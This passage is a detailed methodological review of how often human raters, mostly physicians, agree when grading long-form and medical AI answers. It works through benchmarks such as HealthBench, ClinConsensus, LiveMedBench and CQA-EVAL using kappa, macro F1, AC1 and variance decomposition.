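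If the reference did help, it could have improved the raters' judgment by giving them information they lacked. The expert who gave GPT-3 credit for an environmental cause of baldness, for example, would have had reason to doubt it after reading a reference that explained heredity and hormones and didn't mention the sun. The reference could also have led raters to judge which answer overlapped more with it instead of which was better. Overlap is easier to judge, and raters can agree on it even when they would disagree about quality.

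Fan and colleagues' example suggests that the second effect is at work. The question is why drinking more does not make kidney stone pain worse. According to the reference, drinking produces more urine, which pushes the stone out. Response 1 gives a similar explanation, that the ureters (the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder) widen to let more fluid through, so the stone does not get stuck. Response 2 begins "It does" and describes the writer's own hospital stays. Response 1 wins because it comes close to the reference's key point. Without a reference, a rater might give Response 2 credit for challenging the question's assumption, but the procedure gives none because the reference is based on that assumption.

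The procedure also leaves out qualities that people use when they judge freely. Raters ignored anything not relevant to the reference's key points, and clarity hardly counted, because the researchers considered almost all the responses fluent already. The researchers had used GPT-4o to clean up and reword the human responses, which removed some differences in style. In Xu and colleagues' study, ease of understanding was the most common deciding quality for both experts and contractors.

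How much this matters depends on who wrote the reference. The Chinese questions came from practice papers for entrance examinations, and teachers and professors wrote the references and marking schemes. An examiner who marks by the scheme judges quality as the examination defines it. For the English questions, the reference was the top-ranked answer on "Explain Like I'm Five". Two reviewers checked that each reference covered the necessary points, with a kappa of 0.78, and the researchers dropped any that either reviewer rejected. But a question can have more than one good answer. When Xu and colleagues' experts compared a popular answer with a less popular one, they chose the popular one only 62 percent of the time. A response that explains the subject correctly in a different way would score badly against the English references.

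Fan and colleagues also hired three people with doctorates to make the same judgments. Their judgments matched the dataset's labels 83 percent of the time in English and 77 percent in Chinese. If an authoritative reference improved judgment, the Chinese figure should be higher. However, the Chinese comparisons may have been harder, since they included exam answers by students with nearly equal marks.

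On this evidence, the narrower question probably accounts for more of the agreement than better judgment does. To test this, researchers could have the same experts judge the same pairs with no reference, then with one good reference, then with a second that makes different points. If a reference makes experts better informed, their choices should stay much the same under either one. If they are mainly matching answers to the reference, many choices would change, even though agreement stayed high with each reference.

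The value of 0.65 may also be too high for current AI systems. Fan and colleagues used responses from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model because, they write, raters would have found it very difficult to tell apart responses from stronger models such as GPT-4o.

### A million comparisons, mostly from votes

A dataset that records only one verdict per pair cannot show how often people agree, however large it is. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combined 1.3 million comparisons of long answers from three existing collections: votes from Chatbot Arena, comparisons that Xu and colleagues had released or compiled, and a very large set based on Reddit and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites.

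Preferences in the Reddit and Stack Exchange set were inferred from the scores that users' votes gave each answer, not from direct comparisons. A later answer counted as preferred if it ended up with a higher score than an earlier one, because the earlier answer had had more time to collect votes. The scores reflect many people's opinions, but they don't show how many voters read both answers or would have chosen the lower-scoring one.

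Jahan and colleagues give no agreement rate for the preferences, but they do report how well people agreed on whether a prompt asks for a long explanatory answer. Five students labeled 100 prompts, and their agreement was 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected coefficient that is more stable than kappa when most labels fall in one category. The researchers then used the students' feedback to write a more precise definition and tested it on longer questions from the Reddit and Stack Exchange set. Agreement fell to 0.55, perhaps because those questions were harder to classify.

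Jahan and colleagues also tested how well machines could predict the recorded preferences. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, and a simple statistical model that scored answers on nine qualities all matched the human label 68 to 70 percent of the time. These figures compare a machine with a single recorded verdict, so they don't measure how often people agree with each other. The machines could have often misjudged clear cases, or the verdicts could have come from questions on which people were evenly split. The researchers raise the second possibility, writing that the labels may contain noise because even experts sometimes disagree on the best answer, and that this can lower a model's measured accuracy.

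## Physicians grading health answers against written criteria

Fan and colleagues' raters agreed fairly closely when they only had to compare two answers with a reference. Written criteria narrow the task further, because a rater only marks whether one answer meets a single requirement. OpenAI collected tens of thousands of these marks from physicians for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well chatbots answer health questions. A criterion might require that a reply to someone with chest pain recommend emergency care.

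Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one question, one chatbot reply and one criterion. The graders were 186 of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench, and they applied 34 criteria, a few of which share the same wording. Each case had two to five graders, and 94.1 percent had exactly two.

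Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0 percent of the time. The graders did not all give the same mark in 22.5 percent of cases. OpenAI sorted its questions into seven themes. Disagreement was lowest for hedging (whether a reply expresses a suitable degree of doubt), at 19.2 percent, and highest for context seeking (whether a reply asks for information it needs), at 30.0 percent. It was 25.8 percent for emergency referrals, and the other four themes fell between 19.2 and 25.8 percent.

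### Macro F1

OpenAI measured agreement between physicians with macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met". The table illustrates the score with 400 invented cases, each with two graders. The counts match the HealthBench totals, assuming both physicians mark "met" equally often.

| | Physician 2: met | Physician 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1: met | 263 | 45 | 308 |
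| Physician 1: not met | 45 | 47 | 92 |
| Total | 308 | 92 | 400 |

The physicians agree on 263 + 47 = 310 cases, or 77.5 percent. For each mark, F1 is twice the number of cases where both physicians gave it, divided by that same number plus the cases where they split:

- F1 for "met": (2 × 263) / (2 × 263 + 90) = 0.85
- F1 for "not met": (2 × 47) / (2 × 47 + 90) = 0.51

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", is 0.68. The low "not met" score means that when one physician marks a criterion as not met, the other does so only about half the time. The 77.5% agreement rate doesn't reflect this, because most of the agreement is on replies that met the criterion.

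Across the seven themes, physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Borgohain and Mariathas also describe agreement between physicians as 55 to 75 percent. Those percentages are probably macro F1 scores too, since the graders were unanimous on 70 percent of cases even in the theme with the most disagreement.

### Chance agreement when most marks are "met"

If two physicians each mark "met" 77 percent of the time without looking at the reply, they agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 percent of cases. Kappa is therefore

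(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This calculation treats each case as one pair of graders. If two of five physicians dissent, the case counts as a full disagreement, even though 4 of the 10 possible pairs agree. This makes little difference because few cases have more than two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas also computed the share of disagreeing pairs in each case and estimated an average of 22.0 percent, compared with 22.7 percent when any split counted as a full disagreement.

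If half the marks had been "met", the same 77.5 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55. Lopsided marks lower kappa because they raise the agreement expected by chance. They lower macro F1 too. Physicians who mark at random have an average macro F1 of 0.5, however lopsided their marks, and if two physicians use "met" equally often, kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus 1. The macro F1 range across themes, 0.57 to 0.73, therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.14 to 0.46.

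Some researchers regard this effect as a defect of kappa. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a medical test built from online discussions with verified physicians, uses Gwet's AC1 instead, as Jahan and colleagues did for their prompt labels. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two options, the estimate is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of "met" marks. On the HealthBench figures, chance agreement is then 35 percent and AC1 is 0.65, nearly double the kappa.

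In Yan and colleagues' own data, AC1 was high even though two physicians seldom rejected the same criteria. The physicians judged whether each of 292 criteria was accurate and relevant. One approved 95.9 percent of them and the other 91.1 percent, and AC1 was 0.89, which is almost perfect on a common scale. These figures imply that the physicians agreed on about 264 criteria, but only about 5 of these were criteria they both rejected. On about 28 others, one approved and the other rejected. Kappa calculated from these counts is about 0.22.

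AC1 suits a researcher who only wants to know how often two physicians give the same mark. HealthBench is meant to identify replies that fall short, so agreement on "not met" matters most, and the kappa of 0.36 describes that agreement better than AC1 does.

### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to find out how much of the variation in the marks comes from the physician and how much from the criterion. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. Variance measures how far the marks spread around their average, and the method splits it into parts:

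1. Some physicians are more lenient than others. Allowing for the criteria each one graded, this contributes a variance of 0.0043. Its square root is about 0.07, so a typical physician marks "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average.
2. Some criteria are easier to meet than others. This contributes 0.0286, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 17 points.
3. The remainder, which neither the physician nor the criterion explains, is 0.1477.

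The physician accounts for 2.4 percent of the total of 0.1807, the criterion for 15.8 percent and the remainder for 81.8 percent.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to two kinds of noise described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise is a rater's individual reaction to particular cases, and occasion noise is the same rater's inconsistency from one time to the next. But Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also contains differences between replies that physicians agree about. Suppose one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another recommends rest. If two physicians both mark a criterion as met by the first reply and not met by the second, they agree completely, but the difference between the replies still adds to the remainder.

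The disagreement rate gives a rough split of the remaining variance. Two marks on the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or 62 percent of the total. Subtracting the 2.4 percent due to leniency leaves about 60 percent unexplained. The rest of the remaining variance, about 22 percent of the total, is due to the case.

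| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Case (differences between replies that physicians agree about) | about 22% |
| Physician (general leniency) | 2.4% |
| Unexplained | about 60% |

The criterion and the case together account for about 38 percent of the variation in physicians' grades. This is close to the kappa of 0.36, which also measures how much of the variation two physicians share.

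The physician's small share means that harsh or generous graders are not the main source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians as outliers, but removing their marks lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Two physicians who each mark "met" 77 percent of the time can still disagree about which replies fail.

Borgohain and Mariathas compare the 2.4 percent with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 among clinicians who scored answers on a scale in another evaluation, and suggest that marking criteria only as met or not met may hide some of the variation. But the 2.4 percent reflects differences between raters and the 0.43 reflects differences between answers, so the comparable HealthBench figure is about 0.38.

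The unexplained 60 percent combines stable differences of opinion with slips and changes of mind. These cannot be separated because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies showing atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. From this they suggest that inconsistency could make up 20 to 40 percent of the unexplained portion. That estimate is a guess, because diagnosing a borderline biopsy is a different task from grading a chatbot's reply.

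### What predicts a split

Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, but the criterion being applied does not reliably predict whether physicians will disagree. It accounts for 15.8 percent of the variation in whether a reply passes and only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the measure.

The wording of a criterion had little to do with how often physicians disagreed. Three AI models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Physicians disagreed somewhat more often on the normative ones, but wording and length together explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in disagreement. The models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative, which may have made the comparison less precise.

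Disagreement among physicians also varied little with the medical specialty of the question. Physicians split on 20.8 percent of cases in family medicine, 24.1 percent in emergency medicine and 25.0 percent in ophthalmology. When Borgohain and Mariathas compared all 26 specialties in pairs, none of the 300 differences was statistically significant. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more on questions in their own specialty. However, they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that person had graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

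The overall quality of a reply was a better guide to whether physicians would disagree. They split on 38.5 percent of cases when they had marked fewer than half of a reply's criteria as met, and on 1.9 percent when nearly all the marks were "met". Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a reply with almost no "not met" marks leaves little room for splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own marks from its quality score, quality explained about 3 percent of the variation.

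The researchers also tried to predict from the text alone which cases physicians would disagree on. Given one case that split the physicians and one that didn't, a model using features such as length and wording picked the split case 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model using a numerical representation of the whole text's meaning did no better than guessing.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

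Physicians could disagree because medicine has no settled answer, or because the person asking left out something important. For example, someone might ask whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning their age or kidney function. A physician who pictures a healthy adult might accept a short reassurance, while one who pictures an elderly patient might mark the same reply as unsafe.

Physicians had separately tagged 711 of the questions with the kind of uncertainty involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed on the 8,526 cases built from those questions.

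| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Graders split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while medical uncertainty made no difference. A different set of tags, on 3,230 cases, showed whether the question gave enough context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3 percent of the cases without enough context and 25.8 percent of those with enough, so missing context seems to be only one cause of disagreement.

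Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the uncertainty tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in whether graders split. The effect matters more in practice than that figure suggests. Most cases have two graders, and even in the worst group they agree 72 percent of the time, so no tag could predict well which cases will split. If the cases with missing context had split as rarely as the others, the split rate across tagged cases would have fallen from 19.2 to 13.3 percent, eliminating about 30 percent of the disagreements.

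That reduction assumes that missing context caused the extra disagreement. The comparison does not hold the criteria constant, so the criteria for questions with missing context may have been harder to apply. For instance, a criterion about asking for more information requires the grader to decide how much is enough. Physicians also disagreed most on the context-seeking theme.

The result for medical uncertainty may apply only to criteria about how a reply handles doubt. The tagged cases have the same average disagreement as the hedging theme, 19.2 percent, so they are probably the cases in that theme, which uses such criteria. Two physicians can easily agree that a reply admits the evidence is unclear, even if they would disagree about which treatment to choose. The finding is therefore good evidence that medical uncertainty does not make replies harder to grade on these criteria, but weaker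 evidence that physicians would agree on what to recommend when the evidence is unclear.

### Thirty criteria for each case

All 34 criteria in the agreement data are general ones that OpenAI applied to many conversations. The full HealthBench test has 48,562 criteria, according to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who compare it with their own test of Chinese medical questions in *ClinConsensus*. Their physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases, each consisting of a patient's situation and a question about it. About 42 percent of the criteria appear in only one case.

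Two groups of physicians independently graded the replies of 11 AI models to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 marks per group. The first group had 90 physicians, including 80 residents (doctors still training in a specialty). The second had 45 physicians, who were more experienced and included no residents. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model.

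The first group marked 51.0 percent of the criteria as met and the second 54.3 percent. With marks split this evenly between met and not met, a macro F1 of 0.77 corresponds to about 77 percent agreement, almost exactly the same as in HealthBench. But chance agreement is 50 percent, compared with 65 percent in HealthBench, so kappa is about 0.54 rather than 0.36.

Zheng and colleagues looked at why agreement differed between models. For the three models with the highest agreement, only 5 to 7 percent of the cases had a macro F1 below 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, the two with the lowest, more than 28 percent did. The paper describes two such cases:

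- A patient with long-standing diabetes reported dizziness, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the high blood pressure and the warning signs, but macro F1 between the groups was 0.25. At that value, they cannot have agreed on more than about half of the criteria. For a reply by Grok 4.1 Fast to the same patient, macro F1 was 0.92.
- A woman had an inflammation of the blood vessels in her brain. Kimi K2.5 gave a coherent summary of the disease and its treatment, with a macro F1 of 0.30. A reply by DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.88.

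In both cases, the disputed criteria asked for explicit instructions, such as when to seek emergency care, when to order a particular scan, or not to change medication without advice. The less explicit replies only implied these instructions or stated them broadly, and physicians disagreed over whether that was enough. This is a disagreement about how to grade implied advice, so a rule in the grading instructions could settle it where more medical knowledge would not.

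The explanation fits these two examples, but agreement may also have differed between models because some had fewer graders. The four models with the highest agreement each had 21 to 31 graders in the second group, while the other seven had 4 to 12. A few unusually strict or lenient graders in a small team would affect many of that model's marks. Zheng and colleagues don't test whether the replies or the graders caused the differences.

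### Criteria about specific facts

Yan and colleagues' two physicians agreed with a macro F1 of 0.89 on whether replies met the 292 criteria, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. An AI model wrote the criteria from advice that verified physicians had given in online discussions. It produced about six per discussion on average, more than half of them about factual accuracy. One criterion is whether a reply names norovirus as the likely cause, which physicians can check by reading the reply, with little room for differing standards. The result comes from one pair of physicians and only 50 cases, so another pair might agree noticeably more or less.

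Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other authoritative source. Their physicians also split compound requirements until each criterion described a single behavior. Three chief physicians, the most senior rank in China, then each marked the same 1,296 criteria on one AI model's interpretations of 159 laboratory reports. None had helped write the criteria.

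Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with the shared judgment of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The physicians' average macro F1 was 0.90, with 92 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.81. Agreement with a combined judgment is higher than agreement between two individual physicians because the combined judgment contains fewer individual mistakes. If the physicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, 92 percent agreement with the combined judgment would mean that each was right about 93 percent of the time. Two of them would then agree with each other on about 88 percent of the criteria, for a kappa of roughly 0.7.

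Agreement also depended on what the criterion asked:

| What the criteria covered | Agreement with the standard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating an index or score correctly | 97% | 0.92 |
| Avoiding listed safety errors | 99% | 0.86 |
| Identifying the relevant findings | 93% | 0.75 |
| Naming the evidence that applies | 94% | 0.74 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 80% | 0.62 |
| Recommending next steps | 86% | 0.62 |

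Physicians agreed almost perfectly on calculations, which have one right answer. They agreed least when judging whether a reply had applied a rule properly to the patient or recommended suitable next steps. The same three people graded every row, so differences in skill or care between raters cannot explain the pattern. Agreement on next steps was 6 percentage points higher than on applying evidence, but kappa was the same, because physicians marked most next-step criteria as not met, and lopsided marks like these raise the percentage.

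### The four benchmarks compared

The kappa values in the table are calculated from macro F1 with the rule above, except for Zhao and colleagues' kappa, which they report themselves. The HealthBench average comes from the 400-case example.

| Test | Criteria | Who is compared | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 34 general criteria | Physicians grading the same case | about 0.68 (0.57 to 0.73 by theme) | about 0.36 |
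| ClinConsensus | 30 per case | Two groups of physicians | 0.77 | about 0.54 |
| LiveMedBench | About 6 per case | Two physicians | 0.89 | about 0.78 |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 8 per report | One physician and a standard set by others | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Agreement was higher where the criteria were specific to the case and concerned facts. The comparison is rough, because the tests also differ in language, the graders' seniority and how the researchers paired them. Senior colleagues checked some of the ClinConsensus marks and may have corrected careless ones. The pattern across Zhao and colleagues' six kinds of criteria is stronger evidence, because the same graders marked the same replies.

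A specific criterion leaves less for the grader to judge because whoever wrote it has already decided what a good answer must contain. The reference summary played much the same role in Liu and colleagues' counts of facts. Other physicians may not agree with the criteria. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of their cases, and an independent group graded the answers against the same kind of criteria. On average, the physicians' answers met 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have written briefly or left out points they considered obvious, but they evidently did not think a good answer had to meet most of the criteria.

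## Clinicians rating whole answers and single sentences

HealthBench made grading easier by giving physicians one criterion at a time. Researchers can also narrow the task by showing raters less text. Krishna and colleagues found that raters' scores for long summaries varied less when they judged one clause at a time, but the study covered only faithfulness to a source. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had raters judge single sentences of medical answers on three qualities. They originally called their method LongQAEval.

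### Six physicians and two rating designs

The researchers took 100 questions from patients on a health platform, each with an answer written by doctors, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B answer them too. Most of the 300 answers were a paragraph or two long. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience with patients were hired through a freelancing site, and three of them rated each answer.

The physicians indicated how much they agreed that an answer was correct, addressed the question, and communicated risks. In one design, they rated the whole answer. In the other, they saw the whole answer but rated one highlighted sentence at a time, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Each physician used both designs on the same answers, in alternating blocks.

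For the analysis, Bologna and colleagues merged the five-point scale into three options (agree, neutral and disagree). They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which extends the equal-chance form of kappa to more than two raters. They also combined the sentence ratings into yes-or-no verdicts on each answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence did so. The table gives kappa, with the implied percentage agreement in brackets.

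| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 (83%) | 0.90 (93%) | 0.88 (94%) |
| Relevance | 0.71 (81%) | 0.32 (55%) | 0.29 (65%) |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 (49%) | 0.43 (62%) | 0.27 (64%) |

Rating single sentences instead of whole answers raised agreement on correctness and sharply lowered it on relevance. On risks, the gain was small or large depending on how the researchers combined the ratings, so they draw no firm conclusion. The combined figure for relevance is puzzling because nearly every answer should contain at least one relevant sentence, so under the stated rule the physicians should almost always have agreed.

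The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks, because Randolph's kappa doesn't account for how often raters use each option. Correctness scores for single sentences averaged about 0.97 out of 1 across the three sources of answers. If that means physicians marked 97 percent of sentences as correct, they would agree on 94 percent by chance, which is about as often as they did agree. For whole answers, the average was 0.88, so they would agree on 79 percent by chance, compared with 83 percent observed. This check is rough, since the paper doesn't explain exactly how ratings became averages. Still, physicians may have agreed more on single sentences because they rarely marked one as wrong, rather than because they found the same errors.

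### Why the better design depends on the quality

Bologna and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a physician can check a factual claim by reading the sentence that makes it, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant.

A patient asked what causes ringworm. GPT-4 said that fungi cause it, described how it spreads, and ended with a sentence on antifungal treatment. Most physicians would agree that the whole answer addresses the question. The last sentence is harder to rate alone, because the patient didn't ask about treatment but would probably want to know about it. One physician could call it relevant and another a digression.

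To judge whether an answer communicates risks, a physician has to decide which risks it should have mentioned. An answer about whether the acne drug Accutane could affect a baby clearly has to mention birth defects, but it is much less obvious that an answer to the ringworm question needs any warning. Highlighting a sentence doesn't help the physician decide this. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, which would specify in advance what an answer has to include.

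The physicians' comments fit this explanation. One found highlighted sentences tricky because they still had to be read in context. Another found rating single sentences more demanding but felt able to judge more deeply.

Whether doctors or models were rated most accurate also depended on the design. When physicians rated whole answers, those written by doctors scored 0.78 for correctness, well below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When they rated single sentences, the doctors' answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues think raters may have mistaken the models' longer, more elaborate answers for more correct ones. Physicians may also have marked down short answers for omissions, which can't be seen when rating one sentence at a time.

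### Repeated ratings and smaller samples of sentences

At the end of the study, each physician rated six answers from the beginning again. This gives a small measure of within-rater consistency.

| Quality | Same rating again, whole answer | Same rating again, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Relevance | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Communicating risks | 47.2% | 66.7% |

When physicians rated whole answers for risks, they matched their own earlier rating 47 percent of the time and another physician's 49 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be inconsistency, since physicians with firm but different views about how much warning an answer needs would have agreed with themselves far more often than with each other. For correctness, they agreed with themselves 97 percent of the time and with each other 83 percent, so stable differences in opinion could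 explain more of the disagreement.

The evidence is limited. With six physicians and six answers, there were only 36 repeated judgments per quality for whole answers. Bologna and colleagues say the results were not statistically significant. The physicians may also have remembered some of their earlier ratings.

Rating six sentences took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. The researchers therefore checked whether fewer sentences would be enough. Scores based on three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores based on all six, and rating three sentences should take about as long as rating the whole answer.

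Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six. Rating three sentences may be enough to compare systems by their average scores, but it is a poor way to find mistakes. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will include it 37.5 percent of the time.

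### Two doctors who used the options differently

An earlier benchmark shows that doctors may agree little when they compare medical answers without detailed written guidance. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues had pairs of doctors compare AI answers to four batches of 100 questions. The doctors had tried the form on a few questions and confirmed that the instructions were clear. The researchers described the answers as long-form but prompted the models to write at most three sentences.

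The table shows averages over the four batches and kappa calculated from those averages. Doctors rated the question's difficulty as basic, intermediate or advanced. For the other qualities, they compared two answers and chose one, the other, a tie or neither.

| Quality | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 42% | 32% | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 33% | 25% | 0.11 |
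| Harmfulness | 65% | 59% | 0.13 |
| Reasoning | 30% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Efficiency (complete without extra material) | 27% | 23% | 0.05 |
| Bias | 94% | 94% | 0.08 |
| Difficulty of the question | 46% | 37% | 0.14 |

The doctors agreed on bias 94 percent of the time, but they used one label almost every time and would have agreed nearly as often by chance, so the figure is not evidence of careful shared judgment.

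In most disagreements, one rater preferred a response and the other chose tie or neither. One reason may be that raters used the options in different proportions. If two raters use four options in the same proportions, they will agree by chance at least 25 percent of the time. On efficiency in the last batch, chance agreement was 11 percent, so the two doctors must have used the options in very different proportions. Across all six qualities in that batch, one doctor chose Response A while the other called a tie in 209 of 600 judgments.

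This seems to be because the doctors varied in how different two answers had to be before they chose one. Practice with feedback might have reduced that variation, although the doctors could also have disagreed about the answers themselves.

Agreement fell over the study. For helpfulness, kappa was about 0.27 in the first batch and close to zero in the last. The first batch compared two small medical models, while the last compared a large medical model with the general model it was built from. The answers in the last batch were probably closer in quality, which may have lowered agreement, but the pair of doctors could also differ between batches.

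### Three students rating answers about hospital stays

A larger study had raters label each answer separately instead of comparing answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about hospital stays. The systems had to answer in 75 words or fewer, using an excerpt from the patient's medical notes. Three people labeled every answer. The paper calls them experts, but its methods section identifies them as medical students.

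| Quality | Labels | Two raters agree | All three agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | yes, partially, no | 58.1% | 40.2% | 0.347 |
| Uses evidence from the notes | yes, no, refutes it | 76.5% | 66.0% | 0.222 |
| Uses medical knowledge | yes, no, conflicts with it | 62.2% | 45.0% | 0.159 |

The students agreed most often on whether an answer used the evidence, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was highest on whether it addressed the question. They labeled 83 percent of answers as using the evidence, so they would have agreed about 70 percent of the time by chance. Chance agreement on whether an answer addressed the question was only 36 percent.

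When two students disagreed about whether a response answered the question, the disagreement was between "yes" and "partially" about 60 percent of the time. Merging those two ratings raised their agreement from 58.1 to 83.8 percent and raised kappa to 0.545.

Merging labels hardly improved agreement on evidence or knowledge, where kappa stayed at 0.236 and 0.147. The definitions may have caused some of this disagreement. An answer was labeled "yes" for evidence if the notes supported at least one of its claims, and "refutes" if they contradicted at least one. An answer can meet both conditions, and the published definitions include no rule for choosing between the labels.

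Students labeling medical knowledge must also decide whether a brief remark counts. In one case, a patient's daughter asked whether her mother had needed the antibiotics she was given. The notes showed that the mother was developing pneumonia. One of the best-rated answers said so and added that untreated pneumonia could have led to complications. A student could label that remark as medical knowledge, or overlook it because the rest of the answer only repeats the notes.

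The students' labels ranked the systems consistently despite low agreement on individual answers. On whether answers addressed the question, a ranking based on one label per answer closely matched one based on all three (rank correlation 0.96). Individual differences largely cancelled out over 100 cases, although the two rankings also shared some labels, which would raise the correlation.

### Correct answers and difficult questions

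Physicians disagree even when an answer is only a word or two long. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, a German benchmark in which five AI models filled a gap in each of 3,800 medical study questions. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They could see a reference answer but received no joint training and did not discuss their ratings.

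Ten physicians rated the same 200 questions. On average, two of them agreed 84.1 percent of the time on whether an answer was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.612 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.598. They agreed much less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of 0.208.

The physicians had written rules for rating correctness. For example, if a question asks which blood group is the universal donor, "O negative" is correct and "O" is too vague. For difficulty, they were instructed only to give a personal impression. Eight of the ten worked in neurology departments, but the questions covered medicine more widely, so how hard a question seemed could depend on what each physician remembered from training. The doctors in Hosseini and colleagues' study also agreed little on difficulty, even though they had a written description of each level.

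Differences in length, style or organization can hardly explain why the physicians disagreed about whether a one-word answer was correct. The physicians probably differed over whether a vague or unusual term was good enough, or made mistakes about the medicine.

The 84.1 percent also leaves out every case where either physician abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of ratings for the easiest questions and 13.7 percent for the hardest. If physicians had not been allowed to abstain, they would have had to guess on some of these answers, and agreement would probably have been lower.

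### Agreeing because both missed the error

Two raters can also agree on a medical answer because both missed its errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. They split each answer at its line breaks into about eight sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then marked which sections contained a factual error.

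Two of these first-pass annotators agreed on about 85 percent of sections. Both found no error in 82 percent and an error in only 2 percent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15. Only six sections were marked as errors by all annotators.

To find errors the annotators had missed, Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 check the sections. They then sent 834 sections to medical experts and, separately, to professional fact-checkers. Annotators had disagreed on 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. In 35 more, the researchers expected an error because they had told a chatbot to insert one, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged any.

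The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections. An individual first-pass annotator caught only about 21 percent of the errors the medical experts found and 20 percent of those the fact-checkers found. When annotators did flag a section, the medical experts agreed 87 percent of the time.

A hypothetical example shows how annotators can miss this many errors and still agree often. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sections contain an error, close to the share implied by the medical experts' verdicts. Each annotator independently catches 20 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the sections without errors.

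| | Both flag it | Only one flags it | Neither flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section with an error | 16 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
| Section without an error | 0 | 24 | 576 | 600 |
| Total | 16 | 152 | 832 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 848 sections, or 85 percent, almost exactly the rate in the study. In 256 of those, about 30 percent, both miss an error. This can happen even if they share no false belief. Each misses an error with probability 0.8, so both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If some errors are hard for everyone to notice, the annotators will miss even more of the same errors.

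The agreement score depends heavily on the coefficient. The equal-chance form used for the sentence ratings in *CQA-EVAL* would give 0.70 for 85 percent agreement, while alpha gives 0.15. High agreement that sentences are correct is therefore weak evidence that the sentences are correct.

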